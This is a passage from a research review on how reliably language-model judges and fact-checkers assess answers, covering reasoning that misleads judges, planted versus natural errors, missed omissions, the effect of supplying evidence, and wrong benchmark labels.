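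| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 76% → 84% | 80% → 70% |

After seeing the reasoning, the weaker judges became more lenient, while Claude became stricter and its agreement with the truth rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. Strictness alone can raise agreement on this dataset, because a judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with the truth 76.8% of the time. Claude accepted far fewer wrong answers than before, but it also rejected 44% of the right ones, up from 9%. Some of those rejections may only reflect caution, because judges were supposed to say "uncertain" if they had any doubt. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the only one of the ten judges whose balanced F1 rose.

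Reasoning can mislead a judge or help it, as two examples from Qwen3-8B show. Asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" is, the model placed the song on the wrong album and then gave a consistent account of the wrong woman. Asked when Toyota first came to the United States, it answered 1958 after noting that some sources give 1957, the correct year. A judge with a little knowledge of the subject could use that hint.

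Showing Qwen3-8B the reasoning raised its agreement as a judge much more on GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, but only because it stopped rejecting right answers. Its agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, and a judge that accepted everything would have scored almost as well, since 94% of the answers were right. Of the 30 wrong answers, Qwen3-8B accepted 12 without the reasoning and 26 (87%) with it, about the same share as on Natural Questions.

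Tu and colleagues removed this distortion by selecting 70 right and 70 wrong answers to competition problems, so that a judge that accepted every answer would score 50%. On this set, Qwen3-14B's agreement fell from 80.0% to 56.4% when it was given the reasoning. It accepted 34% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it.

Strong judges were also misled when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek's wrong answers when they were shown alone and 87% when they were shown with the reasoning. Claude's rate rose from 12% to 63%. The team suspects that DeepSeek's reasoning looks more plausible and better organised than Qwen's, but did not vary plausibility separately.

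### Irrelevant sentences and confident wording

To find out which features of the reasoning matter to judges, Tu and colleagues inserted four general-knowledge statements into it, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They then made some of the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. Neither change affects whether the answer is right. The table shows pass rates on a set of Natural Questions answers, 44.8% of which were right.

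| Judge | Original reasoning | True statements at the start | True statements at the end | False statements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Adding true but irrelevant statements to the start of the reasoning made most judges reject many more answers. GPT-4o's pass rate was 18.4%, so it accepted at most 41% of the right answers, and DeepSeek accepted at most 2%. Both judges had seemed discerning when they read Qwen's unedited reasoning, but the irrelevant statements made them reject right answers.

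False statements lowered Qwen3-8B's pass rate further, but adding more of them had no consistent effect. GPT-4o's rate fell to 7.8% in the version labelled as having three errors and rose to 23.4% in the one labelled all false. The labels are unreliable, since the statement about the Pacific Ocean in the published all-false text is true.

Inserting the true statements disrupts the reasoning's relevance and coherence. The team calls the result an effect of fluency, but each inserted sentence is fluent by itself. The experiment shows that judges penalise reasoning that looks disordered. To find out whether polishing a bad argument makes judges accept it, which this experiment doesn't show, the team would have to rewrite the same faulty argument in a better style.

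Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, ran something closer to that test, but on people. They gave 800 participants one explanation each, some with sound reasoning and some with a planted error, and randomized how confident the wording was. 47% of readers reported an error when the wording was neutral, compared with 41% when it was confident.

### Removing or swapping the question

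Reasoning can also look right because its parts agree with one another. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much reward models depend on this agreement by removing parts of their input. They used the models' scores to select one of several solutions to each mathematics problem. The table gives the average share of problems solved across four datasets. The Skywork model chose among 16 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the Llama-based model chose among 8 by a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model.

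| What the reward model read | Skywork PRM, 7B | Llama-based reward model, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 67.4% | 35.2% |
| Solution without the question | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 66.4% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.5% | 32.6% |
| Solution with a different question | 64.7% | 24.0% |

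Without the question, the Skywork model chose almost as well as before, and the Llama-based model kept about 70% of its benefit. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent and make little use of the question.

The models apparently do compare the solution with the question when they have one. In the last row, a wrong question wiped out nearly all the benefit. It did more harm than removing the question, so the models were not ignoring it. In a separate test with a smaller Skywork model, changing the numbers in the question also altered the scores more than removing the question did, most clearly on GSM8K. Removing the question may do little harm because solutions usually repeat the important numbers.

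Still, a judge that checks for agreement would miss an error that the rest of the solution repeats. The study deliberately used reward models trained to predict correctness, so a judge can work this way without preference training.

### One wrong step in a correct solution

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) planted errors at known steps. They started with 450 solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, drawn from the PRM800K collection of step labels. The median solution had 13 steps. A language model rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it sounded natural but no longer followed, for instance by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". The other steps stayed the same.

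Three judges each did two tasks. In one, they saw the altered step and everything before it, and decided whether the step followed. In the other, they read the whole solution and named the first step that didn't follow, or reported that there was none. They also did both tasks on the unaltered solutions, which gives the false alarm rates.

| Judge | Single step: errors caught | Single step: false alarms | Whole solution: error reported | Whole solution: right step named | Whole solution: false alarms |
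|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The judges reported an error in about nine in ten altered solutions but named the right step in only 56% to 68%. When they reported an error, the step they named was within two steps of the actual error 76% to 81% of the time, and they tended to name a step that was too early. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the solutions that human annotators had fully approved, so many of their correct detections may have been lucky.

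The task setup may explain some of these false alarms. As Mittal and Arike describe it, the input contained only the steps, not the original problem. A correct step that uses a number from the problem can then look unsupported, especially near the start, which would also explain why the judges pointed to steps that were too early.

The judges still raised fewer false alarms than they would if their mistakes on each step were independent. With a single-step false-alarm rate of 10.4%, o4-mini would then flag 76% of flawless 13-step solutions, but it flagged 40%. The same calculation predicts 99% for DeepSeek-V3.1, which flagged 49%. Either the false alarms cluster in certain solutions, or judges are more lenient with each step when they read the whole solution.

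Mittal and Arike also read o4-mini's explanations on the single-step task. When it caught the error, it used phrases such as "does not follow" and "contradicts prior context". When it wrongly accepted a step, it wrote that the step "directly follows" or is "a valid next step". Mittal and Arike suggest that the judge falls back on plausibility instead of checking the step. But a judge that accepts a step will write that it follows, whatever led to the mistake, so the wording is weak evidence about the cause.

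The incorrect steps that o4-mini accepted contained fewer mathematical symbols and more procedural words such as "let" and "substitute", though this pattern is based on only 36 missed errors. A judge can recalculate a changed sign or number, but it may only be able to assess a sentence about method by whether it sounds right.

### Missing steps

In another part of *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was from 0 to 4. Since the middle covers about 60% of a solution, the largest deletion removed roughly 40% of all its steps. GPT-4.1 provided reference scores after seeing the original solution and a list of the missing steps.

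| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

The judges gave lower scores when more steps were missing, but they consistently rated incomplete solutions too high. They were also poor at telling which solutions were more complete. Even with 70% of the middle steps missing, the rank correlation between their scores and the reference scores was at most 0.33.

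The estimate of how much the judges overrated these solutions depends on reference scores that a model, not people, produced. The deletions were also random, and removing a sentence doesn't always remove its content. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, ran into this problem when they deleted facts from medical notes. Only 71 of their 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact was still present elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

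The team used deletions that did pass to compare how judges handled missing facts with how they handled added or altered ones. Each judge had the consultation transcript and scored a flawed note and its intact version separately. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note got the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with a missing one. Ties counted as half, so guessing would score 50%. These judges had almost no room to reason before answering.

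Fox and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a false statement gives the judge text to check, while an omission doesn't. In *C²-Faith*, a judge has to use the gap between the surrounding steps to tell that one is missing. Models in *AbsenceBench* (2025) did poorly at listing what someone had deleted from a document, even with the original beside the edited copy.

### Naming the errors in the prompt

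Judges might miss omissions because they can't recognise them or because they don't look for them. To separate these possibilities, Park and colleagues kept the material fixed and changed the instructions. They used explanations of moral judgments about 400 scenarios, each with an image and a short text. Some explanations were sound, while others had a missing premise, a contradiction or an invented detail. In a generic prompt, the researchers asked the judge whether the reasoning contained an error. In a second, they defined the three error types, and in a third, they also told the judge to look for a missing premise.

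| Prompt | Sound explanations flagged | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Defines the three error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Looks for omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Defining the error types in the prompt raised detection of omissions by 48 percentage points without increasing false alarms. The judge was therefore able to recognise many of the omissions it had missed under the generic prompt. Telling it to look for omissions raised detection by another 11 points, but it then flagged half of the sound explanations and did worse on the other two error types.

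This improvement is circular, as Park and colleagues point out. The definitions helped because they named exactly the errors the team had planted. Someone checking a new explanation does not know what is wrong with it, and the most dangerous errors may be ones nobody thought to list. Omissions are a partial exception because they were the most common error in natural explanations from the six models the team examined. It therefore makes sense to name them even without knowing whether a particular explanation contains one.

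The experiment is circular in a second way, because the team kept an edited explanation only if a model judge working from the same error types confirmed the intended error. This selection favours the prompt that defines those types, so its 48-point advantage may be overstated.

In the medical notes, a similar instruction helped much less. Fox and colleagues started with a judge that checked whether everything in a note was supported, then told it to also check for important omissions. It then flagged 40% of notes with omissions, up from 10%, but false alarms rose from 9% to 32%. The instruction mostly made the judge flag more notes of every kind. Omissions may be harder to judge in the notes because a long consultation contains many facts that a good summary can leave out, whereas Park's team removed premises that the argument needed.

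Asking the same question repeatedly was also of limited use. Park and colleagues ran their check five times on 50 explanations of each kind. The judge flagged contradictions every time, but it flagged omissions in only 28% of calls. If those misses were random from call to call, five calls would together catch about 81% of the omissions. They caught 42%, so the judge kept missing many of the same ones.

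The human participants also struggled with omissions, catching 39% of them, compared with 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details. But some may have thought a missing premise was too obvious to mention. An earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite found no such gap among physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients, so the gap may depend on the reader and the material.

### Planted errors and natural ones

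*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of human readers, used planted errors because natural ones are hard to control when the same reasoning has to appear in several formats. But planted errors may be easier to find, because the rest of the solution is still consistent with the correct step.

Suppose a researcher takes a correct solution to the bookshop problem and changes the philosophy line to 2 × 45 = 80. The last line still reads 100 + 90 + 90 = 280, so a judge can detect the error from the mismatch between 80 and 90. When a model makes the mistake itself, it usually carries the 80 forward and reaches 270, so the numbers agree. A judge that mainly checks for agreement would catch the planted error but miss the natural one. In *C²-Faith*, this kind of mismatch was visible in the whole-solution task but not in the single-step task, where the judge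 saw no later steps.

Planted errors can also look odd. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, asked language models to write realistic mistakes and often got implausible ones, or text that explicitly identified the mistake. Mittal and Arike acknowledge that surface cues may reveal some of their altered steps.

Wu and colleagues also compared inserted and natural errors directly. They trained three small models to recognise and correct errors that a program had inserted into worked multiplication and Sudoku problems, then tested them on natural errors, which similar models had made on their own. On Sudoku, a Qwen2.5 model recognised 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, a Gemma model recognised 83% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while the Qwen2.5 model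 recognised 100% and 78%.

Unfamiliar kinds of error do not explain the drop on multiplication, because the program reproduced at least 95% of the natural errors exactly when the team sampled it 10,000 times at the point of each one. Wu and colleagues think natural errors depend on the context in ways that random insertion does not capture. The models were small and were continuing solutions to toy tasks, not judging them, so the size of the drop may not carry over to large judges. The drop still shows that a high score on planted errors can't be taken as a detection rate for natural ones.

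Comparing prompts or judges on the same planted errors is safer, since the artificial material is the same for all of them. Even these comparisons could change on natural errors if one judge relies more than another on mismatched numbers. Tu and colleagues avoided the problem in their main experiment, which used models' own wrong answers and reasoning, unedited. The judges that became more lenient in that experiment did so on the kind of mistakes they would be given in ordinary use.

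## Fact-checking benchmarks: does the evidence support the claim?

Tu and colleagues asked judges to decide whether answers to factual questions were right using only their memory and the model's reasoning. Most fact-checking benchmarks also supply evidence, such as a news article or a set of web pages, so a judge that still fails must have a problem other than missing evidence. It may be unable to combine several facts, or it may require more or less evidence than the annotators did before calling a claim supported. The annotators also make mistakes, often enough on these benchmarks to change which judge ranks first.

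### From an answer to a verdict

Most systems check an answer by splitting it into claims, finding evidence for each claim, comparing the claim with the evidence, and combining the results. Suppose a chatbot writes about a history book: "It came out in 2018. It won a national prize the following year." The publisher's page gives the publication year as 2018, and a separate list of prizewinners has the book under 2019. Only the two pages together support the second sentence.

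The sentence "It won a national prize the following year" doesn't identify the book or the year once it is taken out of the answer. The splitter has to restore both, for example by writing "The history book won a national prize in the year after its publication". It can also split too far, into "the book came out" and "the book won a national prize". Both would be true of a book that won ten years later, so the checker would never test the timing.

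Many existing benchmarks contain claims that nobody could check without more context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation". *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to screen the claims in 14 benchmarks for this problem, and it removed about 42% of them. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) instead used a small language model to rewrite the claims in JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark built from chatbot answers, by replacing pronouns with names and restoring missing times and causes.

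JSFactCheckBench turned each claim into a search query and kept up to ten results from 1,397 approved web domains, mostly those of governments, companies and news organisations. It excluded two fact-checking sites because they might have revealed the verdict. A query about the prize could easily return the list of winners but not the publisher's page. The right verdict would then be "not enough information", even though the claim is true. In the benchmark, 29% of claims received that label. The search had nearly always found pages for these claims, but the pages did not settle whether the claims were true.

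The comparison itself can also fail on a claim that joins two facts. HallDetect, a system by Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, cuts the source document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which makes 31 overlapping pieces in all. An entailment model, a small classifier that estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another, compares the claim with every piece:

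score(claim) = highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction

Each maximum comes from a single piece, so the score can't add up partial support from two pieces. If the publication date and the prize are far apart in the document, only a piece large enough to contain both facts can support the whole claim, and the model then has to find the two relevant sentences among many others.

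HallDetect then combines the scores with a geometric mean and rejects the whole answer if any claim scores zero or less. With a rule like this, each additional claim adds another chance that a false alarm will reject a correct answer, just as each additional step does when checking a proof. Answers in JSFactCheckBench contain about 11 claims on average.

### Supported by the document, or true

A claim can be true even if the document doesn't support it. If the publisher's page misprints the year as 2017, for example, it contradicts a true claim about the book. The page can also support a false claim, as it would if it wrongly listed the book as a winner.

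FaithBench is a set of 750 news summaries written by ten language models. Its annotators labeled a hallucination (content that the source does not support) "benign" if general knowledge supported it. In 84 summaries, this was the most serious problem. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran their judge on these summaries in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, and it passed 50 and rejected 34. A judge may accept an added fact because it is true, even though the article never mentions it.

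JSFactCheckBench comes closer to testing whether claims are true. Its annotators compared each claim with vetted pages as of a stated date, because the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. For example, one chatbot wrote that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. The annotators marked this claim as refuted because the service is free according to an approved page. The labels still depend on what the approved sources cover.

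### LLM-AggreFact and the small checkers

LLM-AggreFact, published in 2024 with the checker MiniCheck, tests whether a checker can tell if a supplied document supports a claim. It combines eleven human-labeled datasets, which include news summaries, meeting summaries, Wikipedia claims and answers written from search results. The test set has 29,320 claims. A checker's score on each dataset is its balanced accuracy, the average of its acceptance rate on supported claims (TPR) and its detection rate on unsupported ones (TNR), so a checker that accepts every claim scores 50%. The leaderboard averages the eleven scores.

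MiniCheck, the small specialised model that beat much larger judges on faithfulness in ContextualJudgeBench, reads a document and one claim and returns a verdict. According to Seo and colleagues, its developers trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 14,000 examples from ANLI, a collection of difficult inference problems, and 21,000 examples written by a large Llama model. Every example is labelled with whether a text supports a claim, so MiniCheck's training defines a threshold for support, which chat preferences leave undefined.

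Newer commercial checkers now lead the benchmark with nearly equal scores. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.5% for their own system, which is sold by a company they founded. This equals the best published score in November 2026, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so the system could rank anywhere among the top few. JEV, the commercial judge that trailed GPT-6 on problems it had to work out, scored 78.7%.

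GauntletScore puts each part of a claim to two fast commercial models, and in about four cases out of five also to a slower general-purpose one. It counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. Hobbs and Hinson also tested the three models alone on a sample of 2,992 claims, without naming them:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
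| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Fast model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Fast model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General-purpose model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

When given the document, the fast models missed a third of the unsupported claims, while the general-purpose model missed a fifth. This difference barely shows in their balanced accuracy. The fast models were biased towards acceptance, as weak judges were on *Hard2Verify*, but much less so.

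### Claims that join several facts

Seo and colleagues compared MiniCheck-7B with 12 general models to find out where small checkers fall behind. They sampled 1,749 claims from the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets and three others, SciFact (scientific claims), HoVer (claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles) and CoverBench (which includes financial tables and structured data). The table gives macro-F1 after the team corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous claims. The prompts for the general models included nine worked examples.

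| Checker | LLM-AggreFact | HoVer | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 90.9 | 87.9 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.8 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| MiniCheck, 7B | 86.7 | 76.8 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 63.7 |

MiniCheck matched a model ten times its size on LLM-AggreFact but trailed it by 6.5 points on HoVer and 15 on CoverBench. Faulty labels do not explain this weakness, because correcting them widened MiniCheck's gap to o1 on CoverBench from 16 points to almost 19. Unfamiliar tables and data formats may explain part of the CoverBench gap, but not the HoVer gap, since HoVer's evidence is ordinary prose.

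The team then tested whether more suitable training would help. A language model extracted a fact from a Wikipedia article, generated a question about it and found the answer in another article. For example, the fact "computers can execute programs" led to the question of what a program is. After several rounds, the model wrote a claim that combined the facts. The team made unsupported claims by removing some of the articles or changing a detail. They trained ClearCheck, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the resulting 25,200 examples and ANLI.

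Adding the new examples to the ANLI training data raised the score by 5.4 points on HoVer and 7.5 on CoverBench, but by only 0.3 on LLM-AggreFact. ClearCheck did equally well whether or not it wrote out its reasoning before the verdict. Training on single claims with absolute labels had not taught the small model to combine facts, but training on examples that required this improved its performance.

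The worked examples in the prompt helped all but one of the general models. They raised o1's overall score from 85.4 to 88.7, GPT-4o's from 83.3 to 87.3 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 67.2 to 73.9. The choice of examples mattered little, since four other sets of nine gave similar results on the four models tested. Seo and colleagues suspect that examples help because no short instruction can cover all the borderline cases in fact-checking.

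The scores by dataset partly support this idea. The examples raised o1's score on LLM-AggreFact by 5.5 points but lowered it on CoverBench by 3.4, which would fit if the examples clarified what counts as support without making hard inferences easier. But GPT-4o gained 7.2 points on HoVer. Some of the nine examples came from the team's own multi-fact data, so they may also have shown the model how to combine facts.

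### Does it help to check each part separately?

Splitting an answer into parts and checking each one should make a single false detail harder to miss. On summaries of CNN news articles, HallDetect's entailment model caught 52% of the hallucinated summaries when given each summary whole. Within HallDetect, with Gemma 2 splitting the summaries, the same model caught 96%. But precision, the share of rejected summaries that contained a hallucination, fell from 83% to 64%.

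*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52% of the summaries in this dataset contain a hallucination. If the same share holds in the HallDetect test, HallDetect rejected about 58% of the faithful summaries, compared with 11% for the whole-summary check. The two methods would then have almost the same balanced accuracy, at 69% and 70%. HallDetect was much stricter, but on this assumption it was no better at telling faithful summaries from unfaithful ones.

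This result does not isolate the effect of splitting, because HallDetect also changes how the source is divided and how the scores are combined. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test these parts separately or compare HallDetect with MiniCheck. They also found that separating a pronoun from the name it refers to can cause the checker to mark a true sentence as a contradiction.

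Checking by parts also had mixed results in Hobbs and Hinson's tests. On CNN summaries, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while fast model A, which read each summary whole, caught 21. GauntletScore was right and model A wrong on 15 summaries, and eight of those correct verdicts depended on checking one sentence at a time. But on the Wikipedia claims in WiCE, GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for model A. It often rejected a fair paraphrase or failed to confirm a claim over a trivial missing detail.

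Tamber and colleagues found that GPT-4o averaged 73% balanced accuracy over four datasets when it checked claims separately and 77% when it checked whole summaries with the best prompt. MiniCheck also did slightly better on whole summaries (73.5% versus 71.2%). But on FaithBench, whose developers chose articles that automatic checkers disagreed about, MiniCheck did better on separate claims. Splitting a text into claims is therefore most promising when the text is long and mostly right but contains one wrong detail. It can create errors when a claim depends on its context or when the source supports the claim only loosely.

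### What the judge has to see

The clearest way to test how missing evidence affects a judge is to give it the same claims with and without the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) did this on LLM-AggreFact with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it.

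Without the source, these judges had only memory and plausibility to rely on, and they scored less than nine points above chance (50% on this measure). Giving them the source added about 20 points. Paying for a better judge did not make up for the missing source. The weakest judge with the source beat the best one without it by 19 points, even though the most expensive of the three costs at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

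For example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a chatbot replied that the passages it had retrieved did not allow an estimate. The judge evaluated this reply three times without the passages and found no fault, because nothing in the reply itself shows that it is wrong. Once the judge also had the passages, it identified one that gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

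Giving a judge more text does not always improve its verdicts. In the same study, judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as they did with the full source. Hiding the true source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. An article can have many good summaries, and a judge may treat a harmless difference from the reference as an error.

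Kumar and colleagues work for a company in this field, and most of their theory's numerical predictions failed. But the comparison on LLM-AggreFact does not depend on the theory, because it uses the benchmark's own human labels.

JSFactCheckBench measures the effect of having evidence separately from the work of finding it. Niwa and colleagues asked four open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two commercial models to label claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The table shows macro-F1, the average F1 score across the three labels, when the models were given the date but not the original question or answer.

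| Evidence supplied | Four open models | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42–49 | 56 | 59 |
| The passage the annotators relied on | 67–75 | 78 | 76 |
| A long extract from the same page | 58–68 | 72 | 73 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 52–62 | 71 | 71 |

Evidence helped every model, but its form also mattered. The commercial models lost a few points when they had to find the relevant passage within a page, and almost nothing more when they also had to choose among pages. All four open models dropped significantly when choosing among pages was added. A benchmark that supplies only the deciding passage would make the six models look similar and hide the open models' difficulty with choosing among pages.

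The open models did far worse when they also saw the question and the full answer the claim came from. With the deciding passage supplied, the score of one open model, LLM-jp-4, halved from 74 to 37. It labelled 93% of claims as supported, although it was told to judge only the claim itself. Niwa and colleagues suggest that the open models treated the rest of the answer as evidence. GPT-5.1 lost six points in the same test and Sonnet 5 only one, so stronger models largely avoid the problem. The weaker judges in Tu's experiment made a mistake similar to the open models' when they accepted more wrong answers after reading the reasoning behind them.

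All six models were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on side claims. The gap ranged from 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points and was statistically significant for three models. Sonnet 5 was right on 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the side claims. The two groups have nearly the same mix of labels, so label imbalance does not explain the gap. The questions come from misleading posts on Japanese social media, and direct answers concern the rumour itself, which may be harder to check than background information.

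Side claims outnumber direct answers by about 2.5 to 1, so the overall score mostly measures performance on the less important claims. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy of the six models, but it scored lower on direct answers than the next three models in the overall ranking.

Long documents are a further difficulty. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, an Amazon benchmark with documents of up to 94,000 characters. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of 72 on documents of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 62 on longer ones. A smaller model trained for the task fell from 70 to 50. F1 also depends on how common hallucinations are in each length group, so length may not explain all of either drop.

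### Showing the judge what people marked

FaithBench has ten summaries of each article. When the judge checks one summary against the article, FaithJudge, a method developed by Tamber and colleagues, also gives it the other nine, with the hallucinations that people marked in them. With these annotated summaries, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84%. The best result without them, also from o3-mini, was 68.8%.

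FaithJudge still missed 74 of the 396 summaries with a serious hallucination and wrongly rejected 27 of the 203 consistent ones. Adding more annotated summaries to the prompt helped it catch more hallucinations and only slightly increased false alarms. The 84% figure excludes the 151 summaries whose worst problem annotators had labeled benign or questionable. These were harder to classify.

The annotated summaries could help by showing what the annotators counted as a hallucination and which details of the article other models got wrong. The nine examples in Seo's study came from unrelated documents and raised the scores of strong models by only about three to four points, compared with 15 for FaithJudge. Much of FaithJudge's advantage may therefore come from examples of errors other models made on the same article, although the two studies used different datasets. Nobody will have annotated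 nine other summaries of a new document, so FaithJudge is better suited to ranking models on a fixed set of articles than to everyday checking.

### When the label is wrong

When a benchmark label is wrong, a judge that gives the right verdict is marked wrong. To find such cases, Seo and colleagues had four strong models check all 1,749 claims in their sample. At least one model disagreed with the human label on about 40% of them. Another language model then discarded cases in which the explanation for the verdict was incomplete or illogical. Two people read each of the remaining 344 disputed claims.

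| What the reviewers concluded | Claims |
|---|---|
| The claim is ambiguous | 159 |
| The original label was wrong | 117 |
| The model was wrong | 68 |

Only one in five of these disputes was a clear model error. The share would probably be higher among all disputes, because the filter kept only the models' better arguments and the team never read the other 350 or so. In the confirmed errors, the models most often missed a fine detail of the claim (47%) or misinterpreted the evidence (37%).

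Whether some of the ambiguous claims are supported depends on what a reader is allowed to assume. In one, the article refers to the football club Manchester United as "United", while the summary calls it the "Red Devils". A reader who knows the nickname will find the summary supported, but one who relies only on the article may not.

After the team corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims, o1's score without worked examples rose from 72.7 to 85.4, and MiniCheck's rose from 73.4 to 81.2. MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine checkers. The published labels had therefore obscured o1's advantage, though the corrections may also favour general models. The team checked a label for errors only if it differed from the verdict of one of four general models, so it never checked labels that differed only from MiniCheck's verdict. It excluded those four models from the ranking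 but kept closely related ones such as o1.

Atasoy and colleagues argue more generally that benchmarks underestimate current models. They had GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check two sets of news summaries, and two people reviewed cases in which the models and the original label did not all agree. The reviewers covered all 41 such cases in the smaller set, QAGS-C, and 100 of 242 in the larger set, SummEval. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. With the revised labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 88% to 96%, and GPT-5 mini's from 86% to 90%.

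The original labels on these sets came from several experts, so such a high rate of reversal is hard to dismiss. But the reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they saw the models' explanations before deciding, so they may have found it hard to ignore an error that a model had pointed out. When both models reported a hallucination that the label did not, the reviewers agreed with the models in 43 of 44 cases. When both models found no hallucination but the label had one, they agreed with the models in 27 of 40. They reviewed only disagreements, which leaves out any case where the models and the label were both wrong.

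The two re-examinations changed the labels in opposite directions. Atasoy's reviewers found more hallucinations than the original annotators had, which raised the hallucinated share of QAGS-C from 52% to 56%. Seo's reviewers found fewer, and among the CNN summaries in their sample they changed at least 15 of 47 unsupported labels to supported. The original annotators may have been too lenient in one collection and too strict in the other or, just as possibly, the two groups of reviewers had different standards.

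Uncertain labels also weaken the evidence for GauntletScore's best result, its lead on CNN summaries, which is based on only 57 summaries that annotators labeled unsupported. If a similar share of those labels is wrong, some of the system's 12 extra detections may be false alarms that match a mistaken label.

Annotators find long documents especially hard. During training for TRIVIA+, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected up to six opinions on each sentence. To measure how much bad labels distort a judge's score, they flipped 15% of the labels at random. The measured accuracy of a judge with a few examples in its prompt fell from 74% to 66%.

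Using a language model to write the labels distorted the score far more, and in the judge's favour, making the same judge appear 93% accurate. The labels probably came from the same model as the judge with a simpler prompt, so the 93% mostly measured how consistent the model was across the two prompts. Labels that people revise after reading a model's explanation may have a milder form of this bias, which is a reason for caution about both re-examinations.

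### Missing evidence, hard inferences or unclear standards

Missing evidence is the largest measured cause of failure for judges that see only the answer. In the comparison on LLM-AggreFact, giving judges the source closed about half of the gap between their score and a perfect one. Missing evidence cannot explain the other half, because the judges then had the same document that annotators had used to check the claim.

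Small checkers make some of their remaining errors because they have trouble combining facts. MiniCheck fell behind on HoVer and CoverBench even with corrected labels, and training on multi-fact claims helped ClearCheck, a similar model, on the same two datasets. Both models learned fact-checking from labelled claims, not from votes on chat answers, so training as a chat judge cannot be the reason for this weakness. However, ClearCheck started from a general chat model, whose earlier training may have played a part.

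For strong models, unclear standards and wrong labels matter more. Correcting labels and removing ambiguous claims eliminated nearly half of o1's apparent errors in Seo's sample, though the true proportion is uncertain because the search for bad labels was one-sided. o1 also improved when it was given examples of what counts as supported. Both results suggest that o1 often applied a different standard rather than misunderstood the text.

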